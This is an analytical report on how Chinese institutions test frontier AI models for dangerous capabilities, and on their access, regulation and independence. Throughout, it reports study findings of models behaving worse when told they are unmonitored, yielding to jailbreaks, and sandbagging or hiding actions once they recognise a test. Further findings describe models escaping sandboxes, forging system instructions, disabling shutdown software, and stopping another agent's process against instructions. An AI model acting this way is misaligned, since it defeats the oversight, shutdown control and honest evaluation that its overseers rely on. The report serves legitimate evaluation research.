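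The experiment on "uncontrolled AI research and development" measures whether a model is easier to misuse when told that its outputs are not monitored. Its name is misleading, since it does not test whether a model can do AI research. The laboratory attacked each model with jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat safeguards, both when the model was told that it was being monitored and when it was told that it was not. The attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 13% of the time with monitoring and 35% without. With single-prompt attacks, no other model's overall rate changed by more than five percentage points. Attacks over several turns of conversation produced some larger changes, in both directions. Without monitoring, the rate rose from 34% to 40% for DeepSeek-V3 and fell from 29% to 18% for the largest Llama model. Evaluators need to know about such behaviour because it suggests that tests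 can make a model look safer than it is.

### What changed in version 1.5

In February 2026 the laboratory published an update, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models available by the end of January. They included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Eight were Chinese, this time from six developers, though none was from DeepSeek. The update covered five of the seven areas. It left out collusion and the combined area of biology and chemistry, where the first report could give the least reassurance.

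PACEbench grew from 15 scenarios to 32. The team also paired attacking and defending models so that the defender could learn to repair the flaws the attacker found. In the persuasion tests, the team dropped human participants and had ten new models try to persuade other models. The newer reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier ones. Training models to resist manipulation cut the shift in their opinions by up to 62%.

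Several of the new experiments deal with how models change. Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated areas when only 1–5% of its additional training data was flawed. They also studied agents that save memories and build tools as they work, which may lead to unsafe habits that didn't come from training. Reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection. The team saw no clear decline in safety among the agents they observed on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A new self-replication test measured whether models with limited resources would copy themselves to survive when threatened with termination.

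The laboratory has run at least two rounds of tests, the second on newer models and with harder tasks. Unusually, it tests remedies as well as risks. The gap in biology is harder to excuse because the first report had called for "in-depth assessment" of that area.

### ForesightSafety Bench

The second large Chinese evaluation, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026), comes mainly from Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It divides AI safety into 20 categories and 94 narrower risks. The team had gathered tens of thousands of data points by February 2026, and tested 22 models from seven families: Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen.

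The 20 categories fall into three groups. Seven are "fundamental", and six of these deal with harmful content such as hate speech, privacy violations, sexual material and encouragement of self-harm. The group also covers classic problems with AI agents, such as whether an agent lets people interrupt it. Five "extended" categories cover robots, scientific research, social manipulation, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risks. The remaining eight cover the use of AI in particular sectors, such as healthcare, finance and government services.

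A good part of ForesightSafety Bench overlaps with content security, although no category is devoted to political speech. Much of the industrial group concerns ordinary reliability and compliance. Dangerous capabilities appear mostly in the scientific and catastrophic categories, which include biology, chemistry, loss of control and self-replication.

Claude models ranked safest overall, with the DeepSeek and GPT series level with them or slightly below. Nearly all the models did well on fundamental and industrial safety and much worse on autonomous agents, scientific risks, robots, social manipulation and existential risks. Some agents ignored human attempts to intervene and kept pursuing their goal. In strategy games, models deceived other players without being told to. Tong and colleagues reported that risks such as power-seeking grew disproportionately as models gained autonomy.

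DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version optimised for long reasoning, was less safe than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2 on several measures. The team took this as support for a trade-off between performance and safety. One pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule, particularly as the developer may have put less effort into safety training for the specialised version.

The team then applied five jailbreak methods. Llama models had looked robust to direct requests, but with jailbreaks, attacks on them succeeded several times more often, and in some cases far more. Claude models held up well and occasionally gave fewer harmful answers under attack than they had to direct requests. This is evidence that a ranking based only on direct requests can be badly wrong.

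This kind of test mostly measures how a model behaves and whether its safeguards work. It does not establish how much real help the model could give an attacker who had removed those safeguards. Although ForesightSafety Bench covers more categories than the Shanghai report, it is therefore weaker evidence of competence in dangerous-capability testing.

### Other testers

Outsiders have much less evidence about the other Chinese institutions. Andrew Yao's work at Tsinghua on automated evaluation seems to concern dangerous capabilities, judging by the risks he named at CnAISDA's workshop in July 2026. But the workshop was closed, so his talk gave outsiders no scores or methods to check.

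Wei Kai runs testing work at CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry. Chinese rules on generative AI focus on prohibited content, so CAICT may well concentrate on content security and reliability, though this is only an inference from its closeness to the ministry. The ministry has planned a safety benchmark, and a testing centre opened in Beijing in 2026. The Chinese word for safety also means security, so one would have to look at these projects' test items, not just their names, to tell which kind of testing they involve.

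Concordia AI, which co-wrote the Shanghai framework, monitors frontier risks rather than prohibited speech. It also worked with Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models, on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), which has five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.AI. This suggests that at least one Chinese developer takes the subject seriously enough to assign staff to it. However, a framework for managing risks is not in itself evidence that its contributors can measure them.

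### Hard cases

Question-and-answer tests are cheap, quick and easy to score, and a competent university group could run most of them. Long tasks for autonomous agents, and trials that measure how much a model helps people, are considerably harder to run.

**Long agent tasks.** The chained attack in PACEbench and UK AISI's simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, both require a model to break into one machine and use it to reach others. The laboratory's design is sound, but its task is much smaller. It joins three known flaws across two networks, while The Last Ones has 32 steps.

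The difference in elicitation is greater. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at The Last Ones, whereas the Shanghai team stopped its CyBench runs after 30 messages. When a model ran out of messages, the team attributed the failure to its limited reasoning or knowledge, but some models may simply have needed more messages. This undermines the laboratory's conclusion that the cyber risk from current models had "a clear upper bound", since part of that bound came from the test's settings. Liu and colleagues still described a distinct ceiling on CyBench in February 2026. Two months later, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the institute's entire simulated attack. UK AISI was testing a newer and stronger model, so elicitation cannot explain all of the difference.

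Stronger agents would also make the Shanghai set-up more dangerous. In the 2025 CyBench tests, the models had unrestricted internet access, and in part of PACEbench they attacked live targets on a commercial practice platform. This was probably safe enough with models that could solve at most a quarter of the CyBench problems. But in July 2026, UK AISI saw agents with internet access act against real people and organisations, which suggests that the same set-up would be reckless with the newest models.

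**Human uplift trials.** Static biology tests measure what a model knows, but a government needs to know whether the model would help someone build a weapon. An uplift trial addresses this by randomly assigning people to two groups, one with access to the model and one with only the internet, and comparing how well they perform a relevant task. The difference in performance is the uplift.

Shanghai AI Lab called such studies the most direct way to measure the risk, but used automated benchmarks instead and acknowledged their limitations. Earlier studies had found that models with good scores on WMDP gave people no significant advantage over internet access alone, but multiple-choice questions and weak elicitation could also make a model look less dangerous than it is. The benchmarks could therefore overstate or understate the risk, and a better score on the same questions would not fix either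 problem. The laboratory also lacked access to the more hazardous private question sets, such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

The persuasion experiment shows that the laboratory can recruit thousands of people and run a structured study. A biological uplift trial would need fewer participants but much more specialised support, including virologists to design the tasks, strict limits on what participants may learn, and a proper control group. Neither version of the Shanghai report shows that the laboratory has run such a trial.

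### Convergence with British and American methods

Chinese evaluators have arguably converged on British and American methods. The Shanghai team ran its CyBench and biology tests on Inspect, UK AISI's software. CyBench, WMDP and MASK all come from American researchers. Western evaluators would recognise the seven risk areas and the practice of setting warning thresholds ahead of unacceptable outcomes. The Shanghai team also published its prompts, settings and scores in detail, so others can repeat much of the work and find its mistakes.

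One objection is that using the same tools does not make the work equally mature. Tong and colleagues partly agree. They called the Shanghai report valuable but said that it, like other existing evaluations, concentrates too much on known hazards and relies too heavily on datasets derived from older benchmarks. Models may also have seen public test items in training. PACEbench is an exception because it is an original benchmark, which the laboratory has since expanded.

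Interpretation is the weakest part of the Shanghai work. The laboratory proposed its yellow lines for cyber attack, persuasion and honesty using the same results it then judged against them. The honesty line, for example, ended up just below the lowest score. A government cannot learn much about whether a model is safe from thresholds chosen this way, and the laboratory itself described several of them as only a preliminary reference. The work also contains careless errors. Its conclusions on cyber attack give DeepSeek-V3 a 25% success rate on CyBench and DeepSeek-R1 7.5%, while the results table has 10% for V3 and 25% for R1. The mistaken figures contradict the claim they are meant to support, that reasoning makes models more capable attackers.

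On balance, at least one Chinese institution can design and run credible dangerous-capability tests across a wide range of risks, and has done so more than once. It has not yet shown that it can elicit a model's full capabilities, or measure how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause biological harm. Some of this is easy to fix, since a higher message limit needs only more computing time. Better analysts would not fix the rest, which depends on access to models and control over their safeguards. The laboratory noted that Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of its biological capabilities, but the only Anthropic models it tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. It used the developer's official interface, where it could not control any safeguards in place.

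## Access to models and authority to test them

The Shanghai AI Laboratory could send Claude Sonnet 4 questions and read the answers, but so could any paying customer. A serious evaluator may need four different things:

- a way to run the model
- access before release, while the developer can still change the model or hold it back
- a version without safeguards, along with the developer's internal records of how the model behaved in training and tests
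- legal power to demand all this, and to delay or stop a release if the results are bad

The British and American institutes get early access to models, and versions without safeguards, only by agreement with developers. The Chinese government, by contrast, has wide powers over technology companies, and anyone can download many of China's best models. But there is little public evidence that any Chinese institute regularly tests frontier models before their release.

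### What open weights provide

Most of China's leading developers publish their models' weights, so evaluators can run them without permission. In August 2026 an American start-up, Frontier Security, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a sandbox that mistakenly let it reach a list of selected websites. According to Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, the model went straight to the code-sharing site GitHub. The outside test revealed a tendency that Moonshot had not mentioned when it wrote about its difficulty in controlling the agent.

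Open weights also largely solve the problem of safeguards, because an evaluator can remove them using the same methods as an attacker and then test what the model can do. In their framework for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. In other research, models made to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge could regain it after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tse and colleagues consider testing without safeguards necessary before any open-weight release, because ordinary questions and answers show only the minimum of what a model might do in the wrong hands. In this respect, a university team studying Kimi K3 has much freer access than the Shanghai team had to Claude, though it still needs the expertise and computing power to run and retrain a very large model.

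The most serious limitation is that outsiders get the weights only on the day of release, after which the developer cannot recall them. If an evaluator finds a month later that the model is good at designing pathogens, the evaluator can only warn people, whereas the developer of a closed model could add a filter or withdraw the service. Pre-release access therefore matters more for open-weight models, even though they are much easier to test after release.

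Closed models are a second gap, since some Chinese developers release models without weights. TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, acknowledges in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that developers design the safeguards of closed models on their own and that these safeguards are hard for outsiders to audit.

Even an open-weight release usually leaves out the training data and training code, and it may also leave out the agent software that the developer uses with the model. An evaluator without that software has to build its own, and the model may perform worse with it than with the developer's.

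Weights also do not contain a record of what went wrong during development. DeepSeek has reported that one of its models reached GitHub after the company had closed off other routes, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. Moonshot said that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing. Colville found these accounts in technical papers that the companies chose to publish. Someone with only the weights might eventually reproduce such behaviour but could not know that it had already happened.

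### What Chinese rules require

China has more rules on testing AI than Britain or the US federal government, but they differ in legal force, and few concern a model's capabilities.

| Instrument | Legal force | Main demand | Does it depend on capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Binding | Security assessment and registration of public services that could influence opinion | No |
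| National standard GB/T 45654-2025, April 2025 | Recommended | Safety tests in 31 risk categories | No |
| Cybersecurity incident reporting measures, 2025 | Binding | Reports of serious incidents to the authorities | No, on the severity of the incident |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025 | Binding | General provisions on monitoring and assessing AI risk | No |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Government policy | Ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | No, applies to agents in general |
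| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Technical and management measures against a long list of risks | Partly, in how it grades risk |
| Commerce ministry Announcement 48, October 2026 | Registration in force, licensing in draft | Registration, and later licences, for technology exports | Yes, but requires no safety tests |

In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet and AI, issued the Interim Measures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes their requirements. Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration before deployment if a service has "public opinion or social mobilization capabilities". Under Article 4, a provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individual rights, deals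 fairly in commercial settings, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

The 2025 standard turns these aims into test criteria. Its 31 categories cover content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A model could probably meet all the criteria and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The law requires an assessment when a service could influence the public, so a powerful model that a company uses only internally would presumably be exempt. Zhang and colleagues agree that Chinese rules mainly address content and ordinary security rather than catastrophe, but they see the assessments as a precedent that regulators could extend. That seems right, because companies already know how to submit a model for approval, and the CAC could add new tests to the existing process.

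TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says that TC260 prepared this version under the CAC's guidance, after version 1.0 in 2024 and version 2.0 in 2025.

In the new text, TC260 warns that a model pursuing a goal may obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, and even "actively deceive evaluators" or hide its real abilities. An accompanying box describes reports of models that recognised a test environment and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation and intruded into real external systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. This is an official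 Chinese acknowledgement of evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test and behaves differently. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese regulators care only about content.

However, the framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it guidance rather than mandatory law in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He added that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Chinese companies might therefore take it seriously even though it isn't mandatory.

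The framework does take some account of capability, since it grades AI systems partly by their level of intelligence, along with where and how widely people use them. This grading could later become a legal duty. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard ten days after it released version 2.0. They expected China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. The record so far is mixed. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed quickly, but Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed in 2025 that the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding law and preferred to exert influence through TC260.

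The CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy on AI agents in May 2026. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, the policy names "operational loss of control" as a security risk and tells developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from improper behaviour. It also says users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Developers could hardly show that these controls work without testing them, but the policy as described gives no outside evaluator a right to check them.

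China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which could go further. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. Lee and Hedlin wrote in October that the CAC had recently required safety tests, traceability and protection against loss of control, but they did not name the rule. In early November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) summarised reports that broader standards and legislation would follow, with no timetable.

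**Export controls.** The only Chinese rule with a clear threshold for advanced models is about exports. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce published a draft that would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of leading models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains the three alternative criteria:

- at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, which no released Chinese model is thought to have reached (the largest used about a fifth of that)
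- at least two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models exceed, including Kimi K3
- a place in the world's top ten on a public evaluation of, for example, overall performance, usage or safety

Exporters must already register while the ministry considers comments on the draft, but they don't have to test a model for dangerous capabilities to register. China has so far used the 10²⁶ threshold only to keep track of valuable technology, whereas California uses it in a safety law, SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

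The export rules could still become a route to pre-release access. It is unclear whether publishing weights will count as an export. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. If officials decide that publishing weights is an export, they could ask for test results before allowing a release. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so companies also have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final.

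### What developers publish

Reuters reported on 9 October 2026 that SemiAnalysis, a California-based research firm, had reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for the specific model in 31 cases (3.6%). The result was available at or before launch in only nine cases (1.1%). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

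SemiAnalysis used a strict but reasonable definition of safety test disclosure. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the reviewers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a figure or substantive finding on harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general claims that a company had trained or tested a model for safety, or apply a flagship model's result to its smaller or later versions.

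Counting each version separately makes the headline percentage look worse. A company that tests its main model thoroughly and then releases nine smaller versions would score 10%. The total also includes 116 research models. SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, because companies name and count their versions differently. It gave no equivalent figure for American developers, although some leading ones publish detailed safety reports for major models. So the review does not show how much worse Chinese disclosure is.

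According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is more useful than the previous one for judging dangerous-capability testing. The number of small versions does not affect it, because a single well-documented flagship would have changed the result.

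The companies may still test their models without publishing the results. Chinese law requires assessments of many services offered to the public, and providers submit these to regulators rather than publish them. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek has privately evaluated its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities. Reuters notes in The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have said they test their systems regularly. Outsiders cannot check such claims, but they have no good reason to assume they are all false.

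In July 2025 CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, released evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.AI's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that one model's risk was "controllable", three were low risk and nine were medium risk. Zhang and colleagues report that the other two were high risk. One of CAICT's concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. That concern goes well beyond content security, and it is better evidence of CAICT's interests than its closeness to the ministry. But CAICT left most of the results anonymous, so readers cannot tell which models were high risk.

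CAICT's access also seems to depend on companies' cooperation, although a tester under a powerful ministry might be expected to demand the models. For its 2026 evaluations, CAICT is working with an industry body, the AI Industry Alliance, to get companies to take part.

### Promises and company frameworks

The same industry alliance organised the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The companies promised to carry out safety assessments before releasing models and services, and to keep testing throughout a model's life, including with red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. The July 2025 version, which five more companies signed, added a promise to pay more attention to AI misuse in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse.

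The companies promised to test their own models, but the published pledges that Zhang and colleagues quote don't give outside institutes access or require companies to publish their results. SemiAnalysis's count suggests that outsiders can learn little from such pledges, although a company that tested every model in private would have kept its pledge.

The open-weight framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI is more specific about what should happen before release. It keeps the Shanghai framework's green, yellow and red zones but adapts them to models that a developer cannot withdraw once released. The main change is to the yellow zone, where the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by first giving access only to vetted researchers and auditors.

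Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models should reach these zones at a lower level of capability than closed models, because outsiders can remove their safeguards and developers cannot monitor their use. They call for audits with full access to weights and internal states. They want any open-weight model that surpasses the best closed ones to undergo the most intensive evaluation before release and a third-party audit. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change a model, its training or its tools. These terms would be very favorable for a Chinese evaluator.

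Z.AI has already used staged release for GLM-5.3. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through its own interface, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. So at least one leading Chinese developer has let outsiders examine an open-weight model while it could still withhold the weights. But Z.AI chose the partners and decided when the model was ready. The framework is voluntary and names no auditor that a company must accept. It also leaves out loss-of-control risks, on the grounds that there is little evidence that open release makes them worse.

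### Could Beijing compel access faster?

There is a good case that the Chinese government could obtain companies' models for testing, given the power it already exercises over them. Lee and Hedlin point out that it does not face the political obstacles that have stalled federal AI bills in Washington. No US federal law specifically requires companies to report dangerous capabilities. In China, companies held back chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, then released several major products once the rules took effect. More recently, the CAC and the NDRC have sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. The government also blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, after the two companies had signed a deal.

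Developers might also cooperate quickly once they had clear orders. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. This suggests that a new legal duty would change their behaviour more than another voluntary pledge would.

The main objection is that no single agency has both the authority and the expertise. Lee and Hedlin list the CAC, the industry ministry, the NDRC and the Ministry of Science and Technology among the bodies that share oversight. The Ministry of Commerce controls technology exports. The CAC has focused on content and the NDRC on economic development. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark, linked to the industry ministry, for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. China could end up with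 several official tests, none of which measures whether a model can attack a power grid.

Some of these agencies also lack technical skills. Lee and Hedlin write that many of the most experienced people work in private research institutes, which cannot demand a company's best models, inspect its internal records or force it to change anything. This is the same gap between expertise and authority that Xiao Qian described in September. Even excellent contacts in Beijing do not give a laboratory director a right of access to companies' models.

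Divided authority is an obstacle, but probably not a decisive one. Three agencies issued the agent policy together, and several were involved in the Manus case. If the leadership wanted a particular model tested urgently, it could very likely arrange this within days. A permanent testing programme is harder, because someone has to decide which models to test, who may see the results, and which agency can stop a release. Lee and Hedlin suggest that the CAC should set safety expectations and reporting rules, technical institutes should develop and validate the tests, and the NDRC should weigh the economic effects. Zhang and colleagues would add a legal duty for frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to safeguards at specified levels of capability. Neither proposal requires China to create a new agency, but existing agencies would have to agree on their roles.

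The leadership may also not want to use its power to compel testing. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the hosts describe open-weight models as part of China's geopolitical position and say that about 70% of derivative models on the platform Hugging Face are now built on Chinese ones. Compulsory testing before release would slow the spread of these models. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks a major security incident could change the government's mind about open releases. But based on its response to COVID-19, she expects it would close off access rather than share what had happened.

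## Independence from developers and from the state

A Chinese institute with full access to new models would still have to convince people that it reports what it finds. Readers cannot watch the tests, so they judge an evaluator partly by who owns it, who pays it and who could silence it. It can be independent in four ways:

- from the developer: the company that built the model does not own or pay the evaluator, cannot choose its methods or edit its conclusions, and cannot punish it for a bad result
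- from funders: whoever pays for the work, whether a government, an investor or a customer, has no say over the results, and the money does not depend on them
- from political direction over testing: the evaluator decides for itself which models and risks to examine
- from political direction over publication: the evaluator can release a result without official permission, even if it embarrasses the government

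An evaluator can be independent in one respect but not in others. A government laboratory may have no ties to any company but still need a minister's approval to publish. A start-up may choose its own tests and publish freely but depend on fees from the companies it evaluates. Independence also does not make a result accurate, since an independent evaluator may be bad at testing.

### Fangcun's tests of DeepSeek

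Fangcun AI, a small Beijing company, published an unusually open Chinese assessment of a Chinese model in October 2026. It describes itself as an independent third party, and its core members come from Tsinghua University. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】機構：DeepSeek新模型安全表現改善，惟仍存失控越權風險*, the company was founded in January 2026 and incubated by two Tsinghua institutes.

Fangcun ran 34 evaluations, five of its own design, on four versions of DeepSeek's models: V4 Flash, V4 Pro, the V4.1 Flash released in September, and a 17 October update called V4.1 Flash-1017. The team wanted to know whether the models could recognise a test, would break human rules when working alone, and would deceive or manipulate users. The October update was a sensible choice because, in the week after its release, it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform through which software developers access many companies'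 models.

DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing power or special access, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The team used the public interface between 4 and 25 October, and had at most nine days with the newest version.

The October update behaved better than the earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios that involved blackmail or access to dangerous tools. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. In a separate long task, it stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. It could also exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. Fangcun's researchers wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still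 override caution".

The difference between 39% and 2% suggests that the model usually follows a clear instruction to permit shutdown but does not infer one from a warning. A company that uses the model could reduce the risk by adding one sentence to its instructions.

Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. The team also could not see DeepSeek's training records through the public interface. The tests examined the model's behaviour but did not measure how much it could help someone attack a network or make a pathogen, which is a large part of what the British and American institutes test for.

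DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters, whose story Geo News (2026) ran on 27 October. Global Times, a newspaper in the party-owned People's Daily group, covered the report without attacking it and interviewed Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, and its chief scientist. The article began with the "substantial safety improvements" and then described the worse findings as cases where the model put completing a task ahead of restrictions. Li said that the evaluation "does not mean that we have identified safety problems specific to DeepSeek" and presented the findings as examples of problems common to large models.

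Li may well be right, as other companies' models have shown similar behaviour. But the claim is also convenient for a young company speaking to a party newspaper about a national champion. The interview at least suggests that officials currently tolerate, and perhaps welcome, this kind of report.

Fangcun was clearly independent of DeepSeek. It also said that it took no money from any other model developer and decided for itself what to test and publish. Its independence from funders is harder to judge, because that statement does not identify who does fund it. Fangcun also benefits commercially when customers worry about AI security, because it evaluates AI systems and also develops products to protect them. Its chief scientist told Global Times that models need external monitoring while they operate, which is a reasonable view but one that could increase demand for such products.

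### Conflicts of interest elsewhere

The Shanghai AI Laboratory both builds and tests AI models. All eight Chinese models in its 2025 report came from DeepSeek or Alibaba, so it was evaluating competitors rather than its own models. This gave it a reason to choose tests on which its rivals do badly. There is no sign that it did so, and outsiders can check because it published its prompts and settings.

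The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's new group on AI safety standards. AI Safety in China lists the vice-chairs as Wei Kai of CAICT and officials from the national computer emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology. The group will help decide how to test everyone's models, but its chair runs an institution that builds models, and he works alongside officials from security bodies. This weakens independence from both developers and political direction.

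Companies that test their rivals have an even clearer conflict of interest. In September 2026, a team at Alibaba compared its newest model, Qwen3.8, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.AI. Colville reports that the team found Z.AI's GLM-5.3 the most likely to try to leave its sandbox in search of answers. This result suited Alibaba, which competes with Z.AI, although the team also disclosed that Qwen3.8 made such attempts. Concordia AI, which launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in July, is not a developer, but it wrote one risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another, for open-weight models, with Z.AI. It would need to disclose these ties whenever it graded either organisation's models.

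CAICT relies on companies to take part in its evaluations, so a company that expects to do badly can stay away. For its 2026 evaluations, it invited companies to register and planned to test in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. CAICT has also been inconsistent about naming models. ChinAI reports that CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, named DeepSeek-R1 when they found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. But CAICT did not name the Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output tripled under attack. It may have had a good reason, but because it has no published rule on naming models, outsiders cannot tell whether it withheld the name to protect the public or the company.

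UK AISI is in almost the opposite position to Fangcun. It takes no money from developers and has far better access to their models, but only because they agree to it. Anthropic, for example, could have refused the pre-release test that UK AISI and its American counterpart ran on one of its models in 2024. An institute that hopes to test the next model has some reason to soften its criticism or raise it privately. There is no clear evidence that UK AISI does this, and developers' own documents list flaws that it found. UK AISI is also subject to political direction over what it studies, since its new name in 2025 came with a declared focus on security risks.

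The American institute, CAISI, sits in the Department of Commerce, whose job is to promote American business. In 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It used downloaded weights, so others could repeat the tests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that, with publicly known jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models gave detailed harmful answers in 95–100% of tests, compared with 5–12% for the American models.

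Politicians chose the subject of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, since President Trump's AI Action Plan requires federal testing of frontier models from China, partly to gauge the state of international competition. CAISI also measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 12% of its Chinese-language responses, compared with 2–3% for the American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

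Political control over the subject does not seem to have dictated every result. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Three months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Z.AI's model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It rated the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier, and its safeguards and security as mixed. A department that promotes American industry is unlikely to have ordered those conclusions.

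The date of that assessment is more troubling. CAISI completed it on 8 July, after the administration had told the institute in June to stop publishing assessments. The ban seems to have permitted at least one report on a Chinese model. An institute that is allowed to publish findings about a rival country's models but not about its own country's has lost its independence over what it publishes, just as sceptics expect of a Chinese institute.

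### The sceptical argument

Sceptics can dismiss a Chinese state evaluator without looking at its work. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A credible evaluator must be free to publish findings that embarrass its country's developers or its government.
2. A Chinese body with links to the state is not free to do this.
3. Therefore its results cannot be credible.

The first premise is right about good news and mostly wrong about bad news. Suppose that 30 out of 100 models have a serious fault, and that officials let the evaluator report ten of them and make it pass the rest. All ten bad reports would be true. But the evaluator would pass 90 models, and 20 of those, about 22%, would be faulty. Readers could rely on its criticism and would have to discount its approval. When an evaluator publishes a damaging finding despite pressure to keep quiet, the pressure makes the finding more believable.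 (Pressure can also produce false bad news about foreign models, so this applies only to findings about the evaluator's own side.)

A strict reading of the first premise would also disqualify CAISI, at least since June 2026. Some sceptics might accept that, but those who still trust CAISI's findings have to admit that an evaluator can produce useful results without full freedom to publish.

What happened to Z.AI's public list of software flaws is some evidence for the second premise. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reported that the company opened a disclosure site in August 2026, at about the time it launched GLM-5.3. Z.AI's models had found the flaws in other people's software. On 14 August, the list counted 2,436 flaws across 269 open-source projects, with 1,097 rated critical or high in severity. The oldest flaw dated back to 1981. Only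 53 were public, including flaws in the Linux kernel and in the engine behind Apple's Safari browser.

The ledger later disappeared from Z.AI's website. Colville writes that the company now promises there to publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Chinese rules dictate how companies and researchers disclose vulnerabilities, and he concludes that even a laboratory that wants to be open needs the government's permission.

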